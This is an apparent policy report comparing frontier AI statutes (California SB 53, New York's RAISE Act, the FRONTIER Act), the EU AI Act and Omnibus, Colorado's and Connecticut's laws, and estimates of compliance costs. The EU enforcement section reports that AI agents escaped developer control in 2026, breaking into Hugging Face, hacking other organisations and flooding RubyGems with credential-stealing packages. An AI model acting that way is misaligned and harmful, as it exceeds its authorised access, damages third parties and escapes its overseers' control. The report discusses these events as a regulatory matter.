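| **Harm that counts as catastrophic** | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | As in California | As in California |
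| **Public documents** | Safety framework; transparency report for each release | Safety framework; transparency report for each release | Safety framework; transparency report for each release; redacted audit report |
| **Incident report** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
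| **Whistleblower protection in the act** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Independent audit** | No | No | Yearly |
| **Registration with the state** | No | Yes, with a share of the office's costs | Yes, with a fee |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **Start** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

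A developer that meets the strictest rule in each row will usually satisfy all three states. It needs one framework, one kind of transparency report and a team that can report an incident within three days. These three statutes are similar enough that they give little support to a common argument for a single federal rule, that following different state laws is costly.

### Which companies the laws cover

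Amodei's claim that companies with less than $500 million in revenue are wholly exempt is wrong about the RAISE Act as well as SB 53. In both states every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has several duties:

- it must publish the basic transparency report with each release;
- it must report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as a large developer;
- it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models;
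- in California, it must not retaliate against whistleblowers, and it must tell its safety staff about their rights.

CSIS repeats Amodei's mistake when it describes SB 53 as covering only models from developers with revenues of at least $500 million.

In practice, though, Amodei is nearly right. In both states, the penalties for failing to publish a document or report an incident apply only to large developers. A smaller company that concealed an accident would break the law, but neither act provides a fine for it. The exception is in California, where whistleblowers can sue a developer of any size for retaliation. There are also likely to be very few smaller frontier developers, because few companies can pay for such a large training run with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The most likely candidate is a startup with rich investors and few customers. A small subsidiary of a large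 company would not count as a smaller developer, because the revenue test includes affiliates.

The compute threshold exempts far more companies than the revenue threshold does. A developer whose models all stay below 10^26 operations has no duties under either act, however dangerous those models are. According to CSIS, the three models that Epoch AI placed above the compute threshold in May 2026 were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but other developers may have crossed it without saying so.

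SB 53 does little to settle which companies it covers, because it has no public register and each company must judge for itself whether it is covered. New York's registration scheme should help, because the state must publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements. From 2027, outsiders will be able to see which companies accept that the state's law applies to them and ask about any that are missing.

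### The federal FRONTIER Act

Congress has no equivalent law, but Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July 2026. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The state laws use the same threshold.

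As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would place heavier duties on larger developers. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists model cards, which describe a model, and risk-management frameworks among the requirements. These closely resemble the transparency reports and safety frameworks in the state laws. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *FRONTIER Act*, gives the same casualty and damage figures for a catastrophic risk as SB 53.

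PolicyRisk also describes two features of the bill that go beyond California's law. The bill would create a system of licensed independent verifiers, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a developer that breaks the rules, but it doesn't let anyone order a dangerous model offline. The power to suspend models would also revive part of the idea behind SB 1047's shutdown duty, since a developer can't obey a suspension order unless it can turn the model off.

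The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). After Democrats won the House in the November elections, Trahan began to revise it. According to Politico's account, relayed by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would require developers to report a wider range of safety incidents and would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people.

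The duties on self-improvement would extend federal law to work inside a company, possibly long before the company releases anything. The state laws regulate this work only lightly. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage risks from internal use, and must send the state confidential summaries of their assessments. A developer could meet both requirements without telling the public how much of its research its models were doing.

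By the end of November Trahan had released a section-by-section summary of the new version but not its full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Enforcement and incident data

California's law was the only one of the three in force during 2026, and only the state's attorney general could seek civil penalties for breaches of the disclosure and reporting rules. The state did not have to publish incident figures that year. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

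These summaries will contain only anonymised totals, and all three states exempt the incident reports themselves from public-records requests. Even totals may be hard to anonymise because the laws cover so few developers, and officials may leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The narrow definition of an incident will also limit what readers can learn from the totals. In 2026 AI agents escaped their developers' control in several security incidents, but under SB 53 a loss of control is reportable in its own right only if it kills or injures someone. California could therefore report zero incidents in a year with serious failures.

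## What do the broad statutes cover, and how have they fared?

The European Union, Colorado and Connecticut have passed AI laws that apply far beyond frontier developers. The EU's AI Act covers AI in toys, schools and courts as well as the largest models. Colorado's 2024 act covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. Connecticut's SB 5, passed in 2026, combines separate rules on chatbots, hiring and other subjects. The EU has postponed a large part of its act, and Colorado replaced its act before it took effect.

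### How the EU's AI Act works

The act bans some uses of AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists manipulative techniques, social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with limited exceptions. The maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

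Other uses are legal but "high-risk". They include AI that sorts job applicants, judges creditworthiness or prices health insurance, and AI used in education, policing, migration and the courts. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, also counts. The provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the act's requirements. Before using the system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

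The transparency duties are lighter and cover many more products. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, label deepfakes, and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

A separate chapter of the EU AI Act governs general-purpose models. Legislators originally designed the act for AI systems with a specific purpose and added this chapter after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

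| Part of the act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans | February 2, 2025; two further bans from December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025; the Commission can enforce the rules from August 2, 2026 |
| Transparency | August 2, 2026; marking by older systems from December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

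### The rules for general-purpose models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that this class begins at 10^25 operations, but the Commission can add smaller models to it. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the systemic risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

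The act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still obey the act, but has to show its compliance another way. LawAI reports that the Commission has indicated it will mainly monitor whether signatories follow the code, and has promised them "increased trust".

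The act's provisions can be hard to tell apart from the code's. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the act requires providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, but CSIS finds no such requirement in the act's text.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Larkspur, the fictional developer with $2 billion in revenue, could therefore be fined up to $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

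### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if talking fails, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides into two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal talks. The other asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor models after release.

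The AI agents that had escaped their developers' control that summer were a harder test. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. The Commission questioned both companies in October and again on November 6, when it asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

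In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson for the Commission said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The act may not cover these incidents. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official argued the act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The companies could contest that reading in court.

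LawAI also points out that legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the chapter on models. The definition includes serious harm to property, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The attack on Hugging Face damaged none, so the definition may not cover it. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

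The Commission can at least ask follow-up questions. LawAI notes that nothing in SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a second report. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaigners point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### What the Omnibus postponed

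The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026. It delayed the start of the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and of those on high-risk products from August 2027 to August 2028.

According to Legal 500, the law's introductory recitals give two reasons: the harmonised standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that companies can follow to meet a legal requirement. Without them, the maker of a hiring tool has to guess how much testing the law requires. Legislators nevertheless chose fixed dates, so the rules will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing.

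The delay will still matter after December 2027, because a high-risk system already on the market by then will come under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The maker of a recruitment tool therefore has a reason to launch it before that date and avoid major changes to its design afterwards.

Other parts of the Omnibus strengthened the act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office and a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The Omnibus also added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material and AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

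### An ordinary harm

A broad law such as the ban on intimate images can cover harms that a frontier statute can't. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photo to an app that turns it into a realistic nude. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law place no duty on the app's maker, because it has never trained a model using anywhere near 10^26 operations and the harm involves no deaths.

In the EU, the maker has been breaking the law since December 2, 2026, and faces the highest level of fine. The colleague can complain to the authorities or go to court herself, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The act probably places no duty on the man because it exempts personal use, so she would have to pursue him under other laws.

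Makers of general image tools can also break the ban. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a maker does so if the tool's purpose is to produce such images, or if the maker lacks adequate safeguards and users could foreseeably and repeatedly get the images without significant technical changes. A line in the terms of service would probably not be an adequate safeguard. A tool is not illegal just because it can produce the images.

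But the original act contained no such ban, and legislators had to add it two years later. An American state could pass the same ban as a short law of its own. The high-risk rules are harder to replace with a list of specific bans, because they require some deployers to look for possible harms to people's rights before anyone complains.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado tried to impose a similar duty with a 2024 act that applied to developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. Alston & Bird describe these as AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions in areas such as education, employment, financial services, health care, housing and insurance. The act created an affirmative duty to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and it required impact assessments. A company that used AI to screen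 job applicants would have had to look for bias even if no applicant had complained.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but expressed reservations and called for revisions before it took effect. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that attempts to amend it failed in 2025. The legislature postponed its effective date from February to June 30, 2026.

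By then the federal government also opposed it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act. On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while the litigation continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, also said he would not enforce the act that summer. The legislature replaced the act before any court decided whether it was lawful.

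Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, after a bipartisan committee recommended the changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes it as a set of transparency, documentation and consumer-rights rules. They apply when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

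Colorado's replacement law mainly relieves businesses of procedural duties. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says they no longer have to do impact assessments, and attributes the change to mounting concern about overregulation. EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for state AI laws, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. Goodwin and EPIC are describing largely the same duties. A rejected applicant may now learn that software influenced the decision, but the employer no longer has a special duty to check the software for bias. She can still sue under general discrimination law if she suspects bias.

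The new law covers more firms than the 2024 act in one respect, though lawyers often call it narrower. The 2024 act made an exception for small businesses that use AI, and Alston & Bird note that the replacement does not.

### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut passed SB 5 with bipartisan support on May 1, 2026, after several years of debate. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the state did so despite Trump's executive order. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists the bill's subjects, including companion chatbots, automated hiring tools, social media, notices about layoffs caused by AI, and protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. The provisions take effect in stages between October 2026 and January 2028.

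SB 5 is broad because it covers many firms and harms, but it has no general system for managing risk. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) describes it as "a set of separate AI bills linked together". Its hiring rules resemble Colorado's replacement law more than its original act. For tools introduced from October 2027, employers must tell workers and applicants what kinds of personal data the tool considers and where the data come from, according to Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026). They don't have to assess the tool's risks. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) add that the law does not address "algorithmic discrimination", a term that had drawn scrutiny elsewhere.

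### Why broad laws were delayed or cut

The EU and Colorado both required companies to assess and manage the risks of ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring and lending. The EU then postponed those duties, and Colorado repealed most of them. Connecticut's hiring rules never included them. Bans and notice requirements have fared much better than these risk-management duties.

Missing technical standards plausibly explain the EU's delay. The EU mostly kept the duties and changed the dates, as a legislature that only needed more time would. But missing standards don't explain Colorado's decision, because its legislators removed duties they could have postponed again.

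Colorado's law may have been badly designed. Polis had doubts when he signed it, long before anyone sued, and the eventual changes had support from both parties. But the duties never took effect, so nobody could measure their costs or their effect on discrimination. The EU's high-risk rules have not been tested in practice either.

Outside pressure is easier to document in Colorado than in Europe. The replacement became law 17 days after the court blocked enforcement, and the state faced a Justice Department lawsuit and a threat to its federal funding. The lawsuits probably sped up the rewrite, but they cannot have been its only cause, because legislators had been trying to amend the act since 2025. Trump has attacked the EU's technology rules as unfair to American companies, but the explanation in the recitals also fits what EU legislators did.

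It is also unclear whether breadth was the problem. SB 1047 covered very few companies and still failed, and legislators removed compulsory audits from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they became law. Colorado's replacement passed easily even though it dropped the exception for small businesses. In all these cases legislators backed away from strict duties, whether the law covered a handful of firms or thousands. Breadth may still make strict duties harder to pass, because more businesses have a reason to object.

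The EU's new deadline will help distinguish between these explanations. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the high-risk rules begin on time, the official reason for the delay will look sound. If legislators postpone the rules again even though the standards are ready, lobbying or poor design will be a better explanation.

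## What do AI rules cost, and who pays?

Most published estimates of the cost of AI rules count the staff time and outside fees that companies need to comply. These costs are small for a frontier developer but can be heavy for a small business. A rule can also delay products or discourage companies from offering them. Those losses could be much larger, and researchers know much less about them.

### The parts of the cost

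A simple formula separates the different costs:

> Total cost = firms covered × (fixed cost per firm + cost per model × models per firm) + value of delayed products + value of products never offered

A firm pays the fixed cost, which includes writing a safety framework, no matter how much it sells. The cost per model covers testing and documentation. Under a rule that regulates uses of AI, the firm would pay this cost for each product or system instead.

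Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer with $2 billion in revenue, spends $3 million a year on its framework and reporting system, and $1 million on tests and documents for each of four models. Its total bill is $7 million, or 0.35% of revenue. If a slow outside test then delays a model that would have earned $40 million a month, one month's delay could cost Larkspur nearly six times as much as its other compliance costs for the year. Part of that $40 million might go to a rival, which would hurt Larkspur but not the economy as a whole. Customers who would have benefited from the model also lose, although no company's accounts include their loss.

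Fixed costs are hardest on small firms, which have to read the whole law just as large ones do. A cost of $400,000 is 20% of revenue for a company that earns $2 million a year, and 0.08% for one that earns $500 million.

The formula leaves out government spending. In its Digital Omnibus proposal, the European Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, 15 of whom could be moved from other work. European taxpayers will pay for these staff, whereas New York will charge the large developers for its new office.

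### Estimates for the EU's AI Act

The best-known estimate is that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, made this estimate using a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS led for the European Commission. The study's researchers replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had misused their numbers.

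CEPS had estimated that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of a high-risk system if its maker didn't already meet any of the requirements. The Center seems to have applied that 17% to all AI investment, although CEPS had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Correcting this mistake alone would reduce the €30 billion figure to about €3 billion. CEPS was defending its own work, but it is clearly right on this point.

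The two sides also disagreed about the cost to small firms. The Center estimated that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000 if the business needed a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. CEPS had estimated that such a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS suspects that the Center added a year's maintenance to the highest set-up cost.

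According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left quality management out of their estimate because most companies making AI systems already had it. The Center's author, Ben Mueller, thought the total should include it. Each could be right about different firms, since a medical device maker almost certainly has a quality management system, while a startup selling software for sorting job applications may not.

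High estimates still circulate. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece against the act, claims that a company with 50 workers making an AI tool for certain industries would pay between €320,000 and €600,000 at first, and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. Nobody can yet check these figures against actual costs, because the high-risk rules have not taken effect.

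The Commission expected its original Omnibus proposal to save businesses and public authorities between €297 million and €433 million. It published no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no real alternatives to compare. It acknowledged that compliance weighs disproportionately on smaller companies and that late standards could raise costs significantly. In *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), the Commission said it hoped its whole package of digital reforms would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029, which makes the Omnibus saving look modest.

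### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency estimated the cost of a broad rule before and after narrowing it, which allows a rare comparison. The rules cover automated decisions about people, cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments. In its *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024), the agency estimated how many hours each duty would take and multiplied them by wages. It expected the package to cover 52,326 businesses and cost $3.5 billion in its first year.

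Business groups, legislators and Governor Newsom objected to the draft, and the agency's board voted unanimously to narrow it. The rules on automated decisions now apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision. LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* reports critics' worry that an employer could escape the rules by claiming its software only advises a human. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* sets out its revised estimates.

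| | Before narrowing | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Firms under the automated-decision rules | Up to 52,326 | 5,233 |
| First-year cost of those rules | About $835 million | $143 million |
| Ten-year cost of the whole package | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Initial cost for a small business | $7,045 to $92,896 | $6,058 to $36,950 |
| Later yearly cost for a small business | $19,317 | $15,831 |
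| Later yearly cost for a typical business | $26,015 | $19,750 |

The saving on automated decisions seems to have come almost entirely from covering fewer firms. After the change, the cost was $143 million across 5,233 firms, or about $27,000 each. The earlier $835 million was an average within a range that went up to $1.4 billion. If that top figure assumed that all 52,326 firms used automated decision-making technology, it also works out to about $27,000 each, so the firms still covered would have saved little on this part of the package.

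The fall in the ten-year total is weaker evidence for narrowing. Most of the remaining cost comes from the cybersecurity audits, and the agency lowered its estimate for them partly by correcting an assumption. It decided that existing law already required businesses to follow a recognised security framework, so an audit would take each of them 30% fewer hours. This correction didn't change what any business had to do.

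The last two rows also show the effect of fixed costs. Even after the changes, the agency expects a small business to pay 80% as much each year as a typical one.

Business groups thought the original estimate was too low. In a critique published by the California Chamber of Commerce, the consultancy CMC (2024) pointed out that the agency had counted only wages and payments to contractors. The agency left out the effects of businesses or consumers changing their behaviour because of the rules, such as when many customers opt out of automated decisions and a company has to hire people to make them.

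The Chamber used the agency's projections selectively, though. CalChamber Alert's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) highlights job losses that peak at 126,000 in 2030, but the agency also expected the rules to create 233,000 jobs by their tenth year, and later raised that estimate to 358,000. Both estimates of job gains call for caution because they depend on a large fall in cybercrime, and because the agency raised its estimate of the ten-year benefits from $186 billion to $282 billion after it had weakened the rules. It credited none of those benefits to the rules on automated decisions, because it could not put a value on less discrimination or more control over personal data.

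### How accurate are advance estimates?

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts for 28 rules, mostly American rules on pollution and workplace safety, with later findings about them. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

Forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were much more accurate. Regulators overestimated these costs about as often as they underestimated them, except for rules that used economic incentives, whose unit costs they consistently overestimated. Forecasts of total cost were wrong mainly because the rules changed firms' behavior less than regulators had expected. Some firms were already doing what the rule required, and others never fully complied. A rule that costs less for these reasons also achieves less,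 so its benefits may have been overestimated too.

California's correction for existing security practices and the European argument about quality management both concern how much firms would have done anyway. This is a reason to expect estimates of the paperwork created by AI rules to be too high more often than too low. But Harrington and his colleagues studied direct costs, so their results do not show whether regulators overestimate or underestimate the value of products that a rule prevents.

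### Frontier models

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it costs a developer to comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's Code of Practice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* claims that compliance would be a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model, but gives no calculation.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what the act would cost developers. The Future Society is a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, and it used the European Parliament's June 2023 version of the act, which was more demanding than the alternatives then under discussion. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed that internal tests would take five extra staff three months, all on San Francisco salaries, at a cost of about €362,500. An outside evaluation would add about €101,000, and documentation and quality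 management €360,000.

The total compliance cost is roughly €0.8 million for a model of that size and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26 operations. The Future Society put the investment needed to build these models at €61 million and €2 billion, so compliance would cost 1.34% of the investment for the smaller model and 0.07% for the larger one.

These percentages are probably too low, because the investment includes the full price of chips that a developer can reuse for its next model, and the analysis does not count delay. The final act and the code also differ from the draft. But even if compliance cost ten times as much, it would be less than 1% of the investment in the largest model.

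The cost also depends on how many models a law covers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many will pass the thresholds by the end of 2028. They assumed the computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when the largest models took most of it. They ran the calculation a thousand times with different assumptions. The table gives the middle result, with the range containing 90% of results in brackets.

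| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Every observed count from 2020 to 2023 fell within the range the forecasting method predicted, but this is a weak test because data from the same years went into the forecast. In May 2026, CSIS reported three models above 10^26, which suggests that the forecast may be too high, although three is a minimum. Counts above 10^25 are also hard to compare, because Kumar and Manning began with about 30 such models in April 2025, while CSIS reported about 18 a year later. Both cited Epoch AI, so they must have used different lists.

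The direct cost would not be large even with 165 models. At €1 million to €1.4 million each, the total would be roughly €165 million to €230 million, spread over several years and all the world's developers. More models could strain the regulators first, because they have to read the documents. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could expand their capacity, lighten the duties for less risky models or exempt some models altogether.

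The last row of the table shows another option, a threshold set relative to the largest existing model. It would cover about 15 new models a year, however fast the technology grew. But once bigger models appeared, it would stop covering models as capable as today's, even if those were still as dangerous.

### Do exemptions spare startups?

Startups dispute that the $500 million revenue thresholds spare them higher compliance costs, but Frazier, who reports this, gives no figures.

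The claim is hard to defend when it comes to the direct costs of the narrow state laws. Under these laws, a startup that builds on another company's model has no duties as a developer, and a small frontier developer has only a few, which cost very little compared with a training run.

Indirect costs are more plausible. A startup may pay a lawyer to confirm that the law does not apply to it. A large customer may ask every supplier for documents that the law requires only from big developers, and a developer may pass on its own costs in higher prices. A threshold can also discourage growth, because a company that crosses it takes on all the duties at once. But if crossing it brought a bill like Larkspur's $7 million, that would be 1.4% of $500 million in revenue, a weak reason to limit sales.

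Startups have a better case against broad laws. California's privacy rules cover small businesses, and Colorado's replacement act dropped the exception for them. The EU lets small companies write simpler documentation, but they still have to comply.

CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses and could lead some services to leave a state. Keith reports that his example was online-safety laws that require a company to check users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect to do so. A small company could well struggle to meet both requirements, but the conflict between them has nothing to do with frontier models.

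### Products that never appear

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-studied broad rule on digital products. Since May 2018 it has applied to almost any organisation, large or small, that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Economists have had years of data to search for signs of products it prevented.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left probably had few users, so their loss may not have mattered much. The fall in new apps is more worrying. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so some of the apps that were never released would have been popular.

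To put a value on this, the paper models how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them. It estimates that the law reduces the benefit users get from apps by about a third in the long run. This figure depends much more on assumptions than the counts do. The counts are also uncertain. Most apps were available in Europe, so there was no similar group of unaffected apps to compare them with, and some of the change may have had other causes.

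*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the American companies, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the average deal raised 39.6% less.

This design removes the effect of anything that changed investment in both places equally. But if investors moved money from Europe to America, the American figures rose as the European ones fell, and the gap between them exaggerates the worldwide loss. The working paper also appeared only six months after the law took effect, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce it.

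Neither study measures the benefits of the law. A person whose phone stops sending her location to advertisers has gained something, but she doesn't pay for it, so her gain doesn't appear in the investment data or the model of app use. Some of the apps that disappeared may also have been abusing their users' data.

The GDPR's effects on small developers are still a serious warning about broad AI rules. A duty that applied to every AI product would also fall on many small developers whose products barely make money, and a cost estimate based on hours and wages would miss the products they gave up. The warning applies much less to SB 53, because the few companies that can afford a frontier training run are unlikely to abandon it to avoid publishing a report.

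### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) gives the largest figure in the American debate, an estimate of how much the federal government would save by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, as CFO Dive notes, and these companies would benefit from the policy.

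About $39 billion of the total would come from cheaper federal contracts. CCIA assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive. It also assumes, without offering evidence, that preemption would increase the use of AI at professional-services firms by 20%. Multiplying these gives a 3% gain, which CCIA applies to $1.3 trillion of contracts over ten years.

The other $561 billion is extra tax, and this part of the calculation fails. CCIA starts with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It credits that entire gain to preemption and assumes that the government would collect 17.3% of it in tax. Crediting the entire gain to preemption would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. If preemption instead increased the gain by 20%, in line with CCIA's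 assumption about contractors, the extra tax would be about $112 billion, though that figure would still rest on a guess.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, Penn Wharton's researchers said it was too early to project AI's effect on the federal budget, but estimated that AI as a whole could reduce deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. CCIA therefore attributes a larger gain to one change in the law than the researchers estimated for all of AI.

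The tax assumption is also doubtful. CCIA expects an extra $47 billion in federal revenue in 2030, but Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a Yale team's model in which revenue that year hardly changes if AI raises growth only slowly. In that model, revenue rises substantially only if the economy grows by 3.3% a year.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the saving at up to $269 billion. Contract savings were higher in that version, at $65 billion, because the author assumed a bigger gain in productivity, but the extra tax was only $204 billion. The total more than doubled between the two versions because the author picked different forecasts, so it is weak evidence about the policy itself.

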